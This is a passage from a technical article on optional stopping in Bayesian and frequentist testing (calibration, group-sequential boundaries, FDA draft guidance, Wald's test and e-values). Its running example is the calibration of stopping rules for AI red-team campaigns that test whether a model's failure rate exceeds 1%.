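But all these chances are averages over the prior. If the true failure rate is exactly 1% and the campaign runs until an alarm, with no maximum number of attempts, *P* is certain to reach 95% eventually, because random runs of failures will push the count far enough above its expected value. This is consistent with Berry's argument only because a continuous prior gives zero probability to a rate of exactly 1%. With a maximum of 1,000 attempts and a look after each one, the chance of a false alarm at a true rate of exactly 1% is about 17%.

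### Posterior odds that are right on average

In 2014 the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder defended optional stopping on different grounds, appealing to the calibration of posterior odds. Suppose a researcher runs many experiments and picks out those that ended with posterior odds of 3.5 to 1 for one hypothesis. If the odds are calibrated, that hypothesis should be true in 3.5 times as many of these experiments as its rival. Similarly, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain.

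Calibration holds under any stopping rule. The rule determines the sequences at which an experiment can stop with a Bayes factor of exactly *c*, but each of them is *c* times as probable under H1 as under H0. Their total probability is therefore also *c* times as large under H1. If the prior odds are even, the odds for H1 among experiments that stop with a Bayes factor of *c* are *c* to 1.

Rouder (2014), in *Optional stopping*, demonstrated this by simulation. He compared the hypothesis of no effect with the hypothesis of an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, and generated 20,000 experiments under each. With ten observations per experiment, 3,072 experiments without an effect and 858 with one produced odds near 3.5 to 1 in favor of no effect. The ratio of these counts is 3.6, which matches the odds within simulation error.

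He then stopped each experiment when the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or after 25 observations. About 58% reached 10 to 1. The odds clustered at the stopping thresholds, but at every level they still matched how often each hypothesis was true. They also matched when he drew the size of the effect from a normal distribution, and when he stopped according to p-values instead of odds.

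In *Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, Sanborn and Hills accepted that the Bayesian interpretation of the evidence does not depend on the stopping rule, but worried that the rule can greatly increase a researcher's chance of obtaining the evidence they want. Rouder responded that this chance is the wrong criterion, because calculating it means assuming a particular truth and predicting the data, whereas a Bayesian starts from the data and asks what is true.

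He also tried a case in which the two hypotheses were effects of 0.2 and −0.2 but the real effect was zero, so neither was true. When experiments stopped at 10 to 1 for the positive effect or after 80 observations, they were twice as likely to reach those odds as to reach 10 to 1 for the negative effect. Rouder responds that odds between two badly wrong models contain no useful information under any stopping rule. This is a fair point about interpretation, but it doesn't much help testers who have to act on the odds without knowing how wrong their models are.

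### What happens at a fixed true value

In his simulations with a range of possible effects, Rouder drew each experiment's true effect from the same prior that the analysis used. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) instead uses simulations with a fixed true effect.

One of their examples tests whether a new fertiliser changes the average height of wheat, which is 1 metre with the old fertiliser. The analysis uses a t-test, which compares an average with a given value when the spread of the data is unknown. Under the alternative hypothesis, the effect size has a Cauchy prior, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails that is a common default in psychology. When the researchers drew the effect size from this prior, the posterior odds were calibrated with and without optional stopping, as Rouder had found.

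They then fixed the average height under the alternative hypothesis at 1.3 metres. With ten observations per experiment, the posterior odds were slightly miscalibrated. When they continued each experiment until the odds reached 10 to 1 or it had 25 observations, the odds were badly miscalibrated. In experiments that stopped early, the posterior odds were on average much higher than the proportion of true effects justified. Other fixed values gave similar results.

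A committed Bayesian could object that the prior does not describe a single fixed value. De Heide and Grünwald reply that hardly anyone believes a default prior. For example, the Cauchy prior puts the chance that a fertiliser adds at least 6 metres to a crop that normally reaches 2 metres at more than one in twenty. Researchers choose this prior for its mathematical properties, so a guarantee that averages over it has little bearing on real crops.

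They also propose testing whether someone believes a prior by asking if that person would bet on it. Jeffreys' prior for a coin of unknown bias, another popular default, makes a bias within 0.01 of 0 or 1 about ten times as likely as one between 0.49 and 0.51. Someone who believed this should accept a bet that wins 11 cents in the first case and loses 100 cents in the second. Most of the Bayesians they asked, all willing to use the prior for testing, refused the bet.

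Zhou and Ji prove that if the true rates across a series of trials follow the prior, at most 5% of a 95% rule's positive verdicts are wrong, regardless of the number and timing of the looks. For a developer that red-teams many models, this calibration would mean that at most one alarm in twenty is false.

But the failure rates of a developer's models are unlikely to follow a Beta(1, 69) distribution. Engineers often stop adding safeguards once a model seems to meet the limit, so failure rates may bunch around it. Suppose half the models have a failure rate of exactly 1% and half have a rate of 2%. In campaigns that only an alarm can stop early, about 16% of alarms would be false, three times the proportion that the posterior probability implies.

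### A ceiling on false alarms

The third meaning matters most to a tester who wants to limit errors. If the tested hypothesis H0 specifies a single value, such as a failure rate of exactly 1%, and H0 is true, the probability that the Bayes factor against it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, no matter how often the testers look.

To prove this, let the campaign stop as soon as the Bayes factor reaches 20, or at attempt 1,000 if it never does. The expected Bayes factor at the stop, if H0 is true, is the sum over all possible stopping sequences *x* of

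Pr(*x* | H0) × Pr(*x* | H1) / Pr(*x* | H0).

The two factors Pr(*x* | H0) cancel, leaving the sum of Pr(*x* | H1), which is 1 because the campaign must stop at one of the sequences. A Bayes factor is never negative, so if it reached 20 with probability above 1/20, its expected value would exceed 1. This step is Markov's inequality.

In the running example, however, an alarm rejects the hypothesis that the failure rate is *at most* 1%. This hypothesis is composite, meaning that it covers many values, so Pr(*x* | H0) is an average over the prior within H0. The proof therefore limits only the average false alarm rate. Hendriksen and colleagues call this guarantee "semi-frequentist" because it combines a frequentist error rate with a Bayesian average.

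Under the Beta(1, 69) prior, a posterior probability of 95% corresponds to a Bayes factor of 19, so the average false alarm rate is at most 1/19, or 5.3%. The rate varies widely between models.

| True failure rate | Chance of a false alarm within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 1% |
| 1% | about 17% |
| Average over the prior, up to 1% | at most 5.3% |

Very safe models almost never cause false alarms, and their low rates offset the high rate at the limit. This does not help developers of models close to the limit. Campaigns are most needed for these models, since a few dozen attempts can expose a terrible model.

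In some problems, such as the t-test, the ceiling holds at every value within a composite hypothesis. The hypothesis tested there covers every possible spread of the data. If the prior on the spread has a suitable form, rescaling all the measurements, say from metres to centimetres, leaves the Bayes factor unchanged, so the error rate is the same for every spread. Bayarri and colleagues rely on the same kind of symmetry to extend their frequentist justification of Bayes factors beyond hypotheses that specify a single value. The failure rate in a campaign has no such symmetry. The general solution is to choose the prior within H0 so that the ceiling holds at every value in H0, as in tests based on e-processes.

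Hendriksen and colleagues consider the first two guarantees useful sanity checks for exploratory work, where nobody needs an exact error rate. When health or money depends on a final decision, they expect most researchers to want a guarantee that holds for every value in the tested hypothesis. By this standard, a team looking for new kinds of attack can watch the posterior and stop at any time, but a team deciding on a release needs to know the false alarm and false clearance rates at the limit.

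### Priors that depend on the plan

All three proofs assume that the prior is fixed before the data arrive and does not depend on the stopping rule. Many default priors violate this assumption. De Heide and Grünwald sort priors into four types by how optional stopping affects them.

| Type | Kind of prior | Example | What survives optional stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Prior on a quantity not itself under test, matched to a symmetry of the model | Standard prior on the unknown spread in a t-test | Calibration at every fixed value of that quantity |
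| I | Default or convenient prior that depends on neither the design nor the data | Cauchy prior on the size of an effect | Calibration on average over the prior |
| II | Prior that depends on the design, such as the planned sample size | Jeffreys' prior for a fixed number of coin tosses | No clear guarantee, since the right prior is itself unclear |
| III | Prior whose form changes with the stopping rule, or an infinite prior not of type 0 | Jeffreys' prior for tossing until a set number of heads | As for type II |

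They add that the last two could count as a single type. The Beta(1, 69) prior in the running example is type I, unless the testers would really bet on it. The failure rate cannot have a type 0 prior because it is the quantity under test.

Jeffreys' prior depends on the stopping plan, and this can change a verdict. The prior is derived from the design of the experiment so that it gives equivalent answers whether the tester works with the failure rate, the odds of failure or another version of the same quantity. For a fixed number of attempts, the prior on the failure rate *p* is Beta(0.5, 0.5). For a campaign that stops at a set number of failures, it is proportional to *p*^(−1) (1 − *p*)^(−0.5), whose integral is infinite.

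Suppose the record is 2 failures in 50 attempts, with the second failure on the last attempt. If the testers planned 50 attempts, the posterior is Beta(2.5, 48.5), and the probability that the failure rate is above 1% is 96%. If they planned to stop at the second failure, the posterior is Beta(2, 48.5), and the probability is 91%. The testers raise the alarm only under the first plan, even though the data are the same. Testers who stop on impulse cannot tell which prior they should have used.

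The same difficulty arises when testers compare two models. A common default Bayes factor for comparing two proportions uses different priors depending on which totals the researcher fixed in advance. De Heide and Grünwald simulated surveys in which men and women either supported a party equally, at 50%, or differed, at 45% and 55%. With 100 people of each sex, the posterior odds roughly matched how often each hypothesis was true, but under optional stopping they no longer did.

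A prior can depend on the data. In one regression example, a researcher tests increasing doses of fertiliser, and the default prior changes with the doses used so far. If the researcher plans 40 pots but checks the results after 23, it is unclear whether to use the prior for 40 pots or for 23. A red team would create a similar problem if it set its prior from the first hundred results and then counted those results again in the update.

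Bayesian designers sometimes deliberately make the prior more sceptical when they plan more looks, to limit the type I error rate. Zhou and Ji recommend raising the threshold instead. A higher threshold changes only the decision, whereas a different prior also changes the estimated failure rate and the evidence the testers report.

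## How repeated looks raise error rates, and how group-sequential boundaries limit them

How far testers must raise a threshold to offset repeated looks depends on how often they look. Zhou and Ji measure the effect in a simple trial of whether a drug's average effect, *θ*, is above zero. Patients' outcomes vary around *θ* with a standard deviation of 1. The prior for *θ* is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the trial stops with a positive verdict once the posterior probability that *θ* is above zero exceeds 95%. With at most 1,000 patients and equally spaced looks, a drug with no effect gets a positive verdict this often:

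| Number of looks | Type I error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 100 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 39% |

A chance run of good results can cross the threshold at any look, so each added look raises the error rate. The rate rises more slowly than it would with separate experiments because later looks include the data from earlier ones. Five separate experiments, each with a 5% error rate, would produce at least one false positive 23% of the time, compared with 13% here. The correlation between the results after *n* patients and after a larger number *m* is √(*n*/*m*). It is 0.71 for looks at 500 and 1,000 patients, which largely repeat each other, but only 0.1 for looks at 10 and 1,000, which are almost separate tests.

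Repeated looks also raise error rates in the running example, which uses a Beta(1, 69) prior and 95% thresholds. If the true failure rate is exactly 1%, a campaign with a single look at attempt 1,000 ends in a false alarm 4.8% of the time. This rises to 9.7% with a look after every 200 attempts and to about 17% with a look after every attempt. False clearances rise too, from 6.6% with one look to 10.6% with five.

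### Pocock, O'Brien-Fleming and error spending

Group-sequential designs, in which investigators analyse the results after each group of patients, have dealt with this problem since the 1970s. At look *j*, the investigators calculate

*z*_*j* = (average outcome) × √*n*_*j* / *σ*,

where *n*_*j* is the number of patients so far and *σ* is the standard deviation of their outcomes. This is the number of standard errors by which the average exceeds zero. With a single look, a cutoff of 1.645 gives a 5% error rate. With *K* looks, the investigators need cutoffs *c*_1 to *c*_*K* such that

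Pr(*z*_1 > *c*_1 or *z*_2 > *c*_2 or … or *z*_*K* > *c*_*K*, if *θ* = 0) = 5%.

Many sets of cutoffs satisfy this equation. Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977 that all the cutoffs should be equal. In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed cutoffs that start high and fall:

*c*_*j* = *c* × √(*K*/*j*).

Here *c* is the cutoff at the last look, and a computer finds the value that gives the intended error rate.

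Both methods assume a fixed number of evenly spaced looks. Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed this restriction in 1983 with error spending. The investigators choose a function *h*(*u*) that gives the error they may have spent by the time a fraction *u* of the planned data is in. It starts at 0 and ends at the total error rate, *α*. At each look they set the cutoff so that the chance of a first false positive there equals the increase in *h* since the last look. Two common choices are

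*h*(*u*) = *α* ln(1 + (e − 1)*u*), which gives cutoffs similar to Pocock's, and

*h*(*u*) = 2 − 2Φ(*q*/√*u*), which gives cutoffs similar to O'Brien and Fleming's.

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *q* is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *α*/2. With *α* at 5%, the Pocock-like function has spent 1.5 percentage points after a fifth of the data, and the O'Brien-Fleming-like function has spent about 0.001 percentage points. Investigators can add or move looks, as long as they don't base the timing on the results.

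Zhou and Ji compare these cutoffs with those of several Bayesian rules in a trial with a look after every 200 patients. All the rules have a type I error rate of 5%.

| Patients so far | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Error spent evenly | Bayesian, sceptical prior, 95% threshold | Bayesian, wide prior, 98.3% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.12 | 3.92 | 2.33 | 2.71 | 2.13 |
| 400 | 2.12 | 2.77 | 2.22 | 2.24 | 2.12 |
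| 600 | 2.12 | 2.26 | 2.12 | 2.06 | 2.12 |
| 800 | 2.12 | 1.96 | 2.03 | 1.97 | 2.12 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 1.75 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 2.12 |

The O'Brien-Fleming rule is the most likely of these to detect a real effect, because its final cutoff is close to the 1.645 used in a trial with no interim looks. It also needs the most patients on average, because it rarely stops early. Pocock's rule stops sooner but misses more real effects.

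Another method uses the probability that the final result will be positive, assuming the drug has no effect. If the final test has an error rate of *η* and investigators stop early only when this probability exceeds *γ*, the overall error rate is at most *η*/*γ*, however often they look. In the running example, the final test has a false alarm rate of 4.8%, so stopping early only when a final alarm is at least 96% likely, even at a true failure rate of 1%, keeps the total at or below 5%. Fifteen failures by attempt 600 would be enough to stop, because the sixteenth, which triggers the final alarm, then has a 98% chance of occurring by attempt 1,000. This method is very cautious, since the unadjusted rule raises the alarm at that look after only eleven failures.

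### Matching the boundaries with a Bayesian rule

A Bayesian designer can obtain similar cutoffs by changing the prior or the threshold. With a normal prior centred on zero, the rule "stop when the posterior probability exceeds 95%" is the same as stopping when *z*_*j* exceeds

1.645 × √(1 + *n*_0/*n*_*j*),

where *n*_0 is the weight of the prior, expressed as a number of hypothetical patients with an average effect of zero. The original prior, with a standard deviation of 1, has the weight of one patient and barely changes the cutoff. Zhou and Ji find that a standard deviation of 0.054 brings the type I error rate for five looks down to 5%. That prior has the weight of about 343 patients. It outweighs the data at the first look, where the cutoff is 2.71, and has much less influence by the last, where the cutoff is 1.91.

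In a red-team campaign, the equivalent is a prior concentrated around the 1% limit, which delays both alarms and clearances. A prior concentrated well below the limit would also reduce false alarms, but it would make false clearances more likely.

The other approach keeps the wide prior and raises the threshold. Setting the threshold at 98.3% for all five looks reproduces Pocock's cutoffs almost exactly. Reproducing O'Brien and Fleming's cutoffs requires a threshold that starts at 99.995% and falls to 99.7%, 98.8%, 97.5% and finally 96.0%. A decision-theoretic rule can reach the same error rate with a suitable choice of losses. In Zhou and Ji's example, the loss from a false positive must be about 35 times the loss from a missed effect.

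### How looks affect power and sample size

*Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics of Bayesian clinical trials* (Massonnaud, Manns and colleagues, 2026) simulated a similar trial with up to 500 observations and between 1 and 500 looks. It measured the type I error rate and the power, the probability of detecting a real effect. The simulated effect of 0.11 standard deviations gives a conventional trial with one look 80% power.

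With a very wide prior and a 95% threshold, increasing the number of looks from one to 500 raised the type I error rate from 5% to 40%, but power only from 80% to 93%. With one look, a positive verdict was 16 times as likely when the effect was real as when there was no effect, but with 500 looks it was only about twice as likely. A sceptical prior with a standard deviation of 0.05 kept the type I error rate at 4% even with 500 looks, but power was then only 70%.

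Letting the trial also stop for futility, as a campaign stops for clearance, reduced both the error rate and power. With 500 looks, stopping once the posterior probability of a benefit fell below 5% reduced the error rate from 40% to 36% and power from 93% to 80%. Raising that threshold to 50% reduced the error rate to 16% and power to 24%.

To keep the type I error rate at 5% and power at 80%, the investigators have to raise both the threshold and the maximum number of patients.

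| Looks | Posterior threshold | Maximum patients | Average patients if the effect is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 561 | 423 |
| 5 | 98.3% | 627 | 394 |
| 10 | 98.8% | 669 | 393 |
| 20 | 99.2% | 705 | 399 |
| 100 | 99.5% | 775 | 423 |

Five looks achieve almost all of the possible reduction in average sample size, and beyond ten looks the average rises again. Each additional look requires a higher threshold, so in this design a red-team campaign that looked after every attempt would use more attempts on average than one with five looks, even though each look takes almost no effort.

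### The probability that a positive verdict is right

The type I error rate is how often trials of ineffective drugs give a positive result. Someone reading a positive result may want to know how likely it is to be wrong. Zhou and Ji propose measuring this with the false discovery rate, the proportion of positive verdicts that are wrong across a series of trials. A 95% threshold keeps this rate at or below 5% if the true effects follow the prior.

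Massonnaud and colleagues examine trials in which the investigator and a reviewer have different priors. The investigator's prior determines when the trial stops, and the reviewer wants to know how much to trust the result. The researchers drew each trial's true effect from the reviewer's prior, stopped the trial according to the investigator's, and calculated the odds that a positive verdict was right. All the priors were normal distributions centred on zero, so the odds of a positive effect were even before the trial.

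| Standard deviation of investigator's prior | Standard deviation of reviewer's prior | 1 look | 10 looks | 100 looks | 500 looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 332 to 1 | 55 to 1 | 27 to 1 | 22 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 47 to 1 | 27 to 1 | 21 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 20 to 1 | 6.3 to 1 | 4.3 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 19 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |

Suppose an investigator with a very wide prior reports a positive verdict to a reviewer who expects small effects. The reviewer should be about 95% sure of the verdict after one look at the data, but only 69% sure after 500 looks. The investigator's rule reacts strongly to early results, and many of those results are noise when most true effects are small.

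The odds also fall when the two priors agree. Massonnaud and colleagues conclude that repeated looks affect Bayesian trials no less than conventional ones. This is consistent with Zhou and Ji's result, because a false discovery rate of 5% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, and in the first two rows the odds fall towards 19 to 1 without dropping below it. A trial with one look often ends with a posterior probability far above 95%, whereas a trial with constant looks stops as soon as it reaches 95%. Repeated looks therefore remove a margin of safety that the 95% threshold doesn't guarantee. Massonnaud and colleagues go too far when they say that a positive verdict's informative value approaches zero in "perpetual" trials, which have no fixed end, because if the priors agree, the odds stay at 19 to 1 or better however long the trial lasts.

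In Zhou and Ji's own simulations, the guarantee also fails when the prior is wrong. They ran 10,000 trials for each of 72 combinations of true effects, priors and numbers of looks. When the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.1 but the prior's was 10, the false discovery rate was 0.9% with one look, 5.2% with ten and 22.5% with 1,000. When the true effects had a standard deviation of 1, the same prior gave a rate of only 5.1% with 1,000 looks. Zhou and Ji therefore warn against very wide priors when looks are frequent and effects are likely to be small. In a red-team campaign, an effect is small when the failure rate is close to the limit.

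Frequent looks also make the posterior probability in the final report less informative. The campaign stops as soon as the probability reaches 95%, so almost every alarm comes with a figure just above 95%. An outside evaluator who requires 99% certainty, or wants to know whether the failure rate is above 2%, would learn little from that figure.

### Whether type I error is the right target

Some Bayesians reject the type I error rate as a target. Like Rouder, the biostatistician Frank Harrell objects that the rate depends on an assumption rather than on anything knowable, according to Zhou and Ji's summary. On this view, a regulator who has approved a drug should care about the probability that it doesn't work, given the observed results. Subjective Bayesians call this the probability of "regulator's regret".

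The probability of regret better describes what a decision-maker wants to know, but it depends on the prior, and the developer and the regulator may have different priors. Massonnaud and colleagues argue that the type I error rate remains useful for this reason. Assuming an effect of exactly zero is the most sceptical position a reviewer can take, so it gives an upper limit on the probability of a positive verdict for a drug that doesn't work. People with very different priors can all accept that limit.

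They also show what can happen when investigators set the threshold using only their own prior. For a prior with a standard deviation of 0.25, they looked for the design with a 5% chance of a positive verdict when the effect was zero or negative, averaged over the prior, and an 80% chance when it was positive. With one look, that design needed 121 patients and a posterior threshold of only 70%. The threshold could be so low because, under this prior, most of the harmful drugs are harmful enough to recognise easily. A reviewer who expects smaller effects would find that the same design makes more errors and detects fewer real benefits.

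Zhou and Ji consider the subjective approach ideal in principle but recommend using error rates to explain a design and understand its consequences. They consider personal priors and losses suitable for trials in rare diseases, and false discovery rates suitable for early-stage screening of many drugs. In large trials that support approval, regulators require control of the type I error rate. A decision to release a model to the public resembles such a trial, because people who had no say in the prior bear much of the risk.

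### How much error a rule spends at the first look

Two designs with the same total error rate can behave very differently at the first look. In *From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential designs*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) redesigned HYPRESS, a German trial of whether hydrocortisone prevents septic shock in patients with severe sepsis. The original trial used O'Brien-Fleming boundaries, as about 61% of published group-sequential trials do. The Bayesian version had flat priors, looks after one third and two thirds of its 356 patients, and a posterior threshold of 98.9% at every look, which kept the overall type I error rate at 2.5%.

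If hydrocortisone had no effect, the Bayesian version would wrongly stop at the first look with probability 0.0103, compared with 0.0001 for the O'Brien-Fleming design. The Bayesian rule therefore used about 40% of its permitted error on the first third of the data, and it behaved almost exactly like a Pocock design. He and colleagues attribute this to using the same threshold at every look, not to Bayesian inference itself. They worry that small samples fluctuate widely and that trials that stop early tend to exaggerate the benefit.

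They tried two remedies in a version with four interim looks and at most 368 patients. One used a stricter posterior threshold in the first half of the trial and a looser one afterwards. At the interim looks, the other used the predictive probability of a positive final result, and it used the posterior probability only at the end. All the designs below have a type I error rate of at most 2.5%.

| Rule | Power | Average patients if the drug works |
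|---|---|---|
| Posterior above 99.20% at every look | 80.1% | 242 |
| Posterior above 99.82% in the first half, then 98.80% | 83.4% | 256 |
| Predictive above 84.51% at interim looks, posterior above 98.90% at the end | 83.3% | 221 |
| Predictive above 99.20% at interim looks, posterior above 97.60% at the end | 87.3% | 304 |

The predictive rule with the 84.51% threshold had more power than the constant threshold and needed fewer patients on average. Early results leave much of the final outcome uncertain, so a predictive rule makes early stopping harder without a separate threshold for each look. The researchers also considered a sceptical prior, but rejected it because a prior in a confirmatory trial should represent real evidence about the treatment.

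Aggressive early stopping helps a red team when a model is far above the limit, because an early alarm saves attempts and lets engineers start repairs sooner. It is less helpful when a model is near the limit, since a few unlucky attempts could delay a release.

### The FDA's draft guidance

Regulators have generally favoured strict control of the type I error rate. Zhou and Ji note that the FDA recommended it in guidance from 2010 and 2019, and that the agency expects Bayesian designs for large trials to undergo a detailed review of their priors, methods and simulation results. In January 2026, the agency issued draft guidance specifically on Bayesian trials of drugs and biological products.

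The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) mainly covers trials that use a Bayesian analysis to reach their main conclusion about effectiveness or safety. It treats specifying the success criteria in advance as part of trial design, and has separate sections on operating characteristics, sceptical priors and documenting Bayesian analyses. Under the option Ji reported, of setting the success threshold by something other than error rates, approval decisions could use Bayesian measures such as the false discovery rate.

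The recommendations are not binding. Comments were due by 13 March (BioPharm International, 2026), and the trade publication Clinical Leader still called the document a draft in its newsletter of 5 June 2026.

Regulators and outside reviewers need to run a simulation themselves to check it properly. Massonnaud and colleagues cite a review of 58 Bayesian platform trials, which test several treatments under one protocol. Only two of the trials had made their simulation code public.

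### Calibrating the thresholds of a campaign

A red team can calibrate its stopping rule before the first attempt.

1. Fix the limit, the prior, the maximum number of attempts and the timing of the looks.
2. Simulate many campaigns against a model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit, applying the stopping rule to each.
3. Count how many end in a false alarm and how many in a false clearance.
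4. Adjust the thresholds until both proportions are acceptable.
5. Repeat the simulation at other failure rates to see how often the rule reaches the right verdict and how many attempts it needs.

Both errors are most likely when the model's failure rate is exactly at the limit. A safer model produces fewer failures, which makes false alarms less likely, and a less safe model produces more, which makes false clearances less likely. With 10,000 simulated campaigns, an estimated error rate of 5% is accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points. When the rule depends only on the number of failures, a computer can also calculate the error rates exactly by adding up the probabilities of the possible counts at each look.

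Such a calculation for the running example, with the Beta(1, 69) prior, gives the following results. The last two columns are for a model with a 2% failure rate, twice the limit.

| Looks and alarm thresholds | Failures needed at each look | False alarms at 1% | Alarms at 2% | Average attempts at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One look, 95% | 16 | 4.8% | 85% | 1,000 |
| Five looks, 95% | 6, 8, 11, 14, 16 | 9.7% | 88% | 546 |
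| Five looks, 98% | 6, 10, 12, 15, 18 | 4.3% | 77% | 636 |
| Five looks, 99.5% at the first two, then 97% | 8, 11, 12, 15, 17 | 3.9% | 80% | 709 |

Raising the alarm threshold from 95% to 98% more than halves the false alarm rate, but the testers also miss more unsafe models. Clearing a model only when the posterior probability of a rate above 1% falls to 2%, instead of 5%, reduces false clearances at the limit from 10.6% to 4.9%. The design with stricter early thresholds catches slightly more unsafe models and raises fewer false alarms than the constant 98% threshold, but it needs about 70 more attempts on average. He et al. found the same trade-off in HYPRESS. All three five-look designs save hundreds of attempts compared with a single look when the model is clearly unsafe.

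Because failures are whole numbers, small changes to a threshold may have no effect. At attempt 200, for example, six failures give a posterior probability of 98.04%, so thresholds of 95% and 98% both require six. Testers should check the failure counts as well as the percentages.

A team that prefers to control the false discovery rate must also specify how failure rates vary between models. It can draw the failure rate for each simulated campaign from a distribution, perhaps based on the developer's earlier models, and count how many alarms are false. Zhou and Ji suggest repeating this for every plausible distribution and choosing a prior and thresholds that work for all of them. For a red team, the distributions should include some in which many models have failure rates close to the limit.

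These figures hold only if the testers keep to the planned looks and stop at attempt 1,000. If they reach that point without a verdict and run another 200 attempts, they add a look that the calibration did not include. The simulation also assumes correct labels and independent attempts with the same failure rate. If failures come in clusters, for instance because many prompts exploit the same weakness, a model at the limit will trigger more false alarms than the table shows.

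## Tests that stay valid whenever the campaign stops

Campaigns often don't check their results when planned, because release dates move and results are inconclusive. Some tests keep the false alarm rate below a fixed limit however often the testers check the results and however long they continue. These tests developed from a method for comparing two exact failure rates.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

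Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test during the Second World War and published it in 1945. Suppose the testers want to distinguish a failure rate of 3% from the 1% limit. After *k* failures in *n* attempts, the data are

*E*_*n* = (0.03/0.01)^*k* × (0.97/0.99)^(*n*−*k*)

times as probable at 3% as at 1%. Each failure multiplies this evidence by 3, and each clean attempt multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. Three failures give 27 to 1 before the clean attempts are counted, and 14 clean attempts reduce that to 20.3 to 1. A third failure therefore reaches 20 to 1 if it comes by attempt 17. A fourth failure is enough by attempt 72 and a fifth by attempt 127. At attempt 1,000 it takes 21.

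Wald's test has a second threshold for stopping in favour of the lower rate. With thresholds of 20 and 1/20, testers who see no failures would stop after 147 attempts and accept 1% over 3%. (That isn't yet a clearance, which requires evidence that the rate is *below* 1%.)

Each kind of error has a probability of at most 1/20 because the evidence is a Bayes factor between two exact rates, so the ceiling for single-value hypotheses applies in both directions. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer attempts on average, whichever of the two exact rates is true.

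The average length of a campaign follows from how fast the evidence grows. If the true rate is 3%, each attempt adds on average

0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) = 0.0132

to the logarithm of the evidence, which has to rise from 0 to ln 20, or 3.0. That takes about 228 attempts. The last failure can carry the evidence past 20 by up to a factor of 3, so the exact average, with no lower threshold and no maximum, lies between 228 and 311. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, checked this kind of formula by simulation, testing a probability of 0.5 against 0.65. It predicted an average of 65.6 observations to reach 20 to 1, and the simulated average was 68.2. The standard deviation was 53, so a single campaign can take much more or less time than the formula suggests.

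### Evidence as a gambler's money

That ceiling covers only the two rates being compared, but a false alarm can happen at any rate up to 1%. A gambling argument covers all the rates in that range.

A hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and bets on every attempt. The bookmaker's odds are fair if the failure rate is exactly 1%, so a winning dollar returns 100 dollars on "failure" and 1/0.99 dollars on "clean". Before each attempt, the gambler puts 3% of the money on failure and 97% on clean. A failure then triples the money, since 0.03 × 100 = 3, and a clean attempt multiplies it by 0.97/0.99. The gambler's money therefore always equals Wald's likelihood ratio.

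If the true failure rate is *r*, the expected multiplier on each attempt is

3*r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.97/0.99.

At *r* = 1% this is exactly 1, and the game is fair. At 0.5% it is 0.99, so the gambler loses on average. No rate at or below the limit gives the gambler an advantage.

Statisticians call such a process an e-process. It is never negative, and for every rate that the tested hypothesis allows, its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time, including one that depends on the results so far. Its value when the testers stop is an e-value.

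Ville's inequality limits the false alarm rate. If the tested hypothesis is true, the probability that an e-process *ever* reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*. To prove this for a threshold of 20, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20 dollars, or after attempt 1,000 if that never happens. No bet was favourable, so the gambler's expected money on stopping is at most 1 dollar. As with a Bayes factor, Markov's inequality then limits the chance of stopping with 20 dollars or more to 1/20. The same argument gives the same bound for any maximum number of attempts.

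If the true failure rate is exactly 1%, a posterior probability is certain to cross its threshold eventually, but the gambler's evidence has at least a 95% chance of never reaching 20, even if the campaign never ends. The proof requires only that each attempt's chance of failure, given all earlier results, be at most 1%, so the attempts need not be independent.

Jean Ville published the inequality in 1939, several years before Wald's test (Sokolova and Sokolov, *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, 2026). Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk later developed the gambling interpretation into a general theory of testing.

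### A prior on rates above the limit

The gambler had to choose 3% as the rate to bet on, but testers rarely know how unsafe an unsafe model will be. They can express their uncertainty as a prior, and the limit on the false alarm rate holds whichever prior they choose.

Let the gambler divide the first dollar among many accounts, one for each rate *q* above the limit, in the proportions given by the prior. Each account then bets on its own rate. Its expected multiplier, if the true rate is *r*, is

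*r* × *q*/0.01 + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *q*)/0.99.

This equals 1 when *r* is 1%. It is smaller when *r* is below 1%, because *q* is above the limit, so a failure increases the money in the account and a clean attempt decreases it. If the model meets the limit, no account has a positive expected profit, and neither does the total, however the gambler divided the dollar. The total is therefore an e-process under every prior that is fixed in advance and puts all its weight above the limit.

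In Bayesian terms, the total is a Bayes factor. Its numerator averages the probability of the data over a prior on rates above 1%, and its denominator is the probability of the data at exactly 1%. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2020) states that when the tested hypothesis is a single value, every Bayes factor against it is an e-value, whatever the prior on the alternative, but that most Bayes factors are not e-values when the hypothesis covers many values. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, each prior on the alternative has a matching prior on the tested hypothesis that makes the Bayes factor an e-value. For a failure rate, the matching prior puts all its weight on the limit, here 1%.

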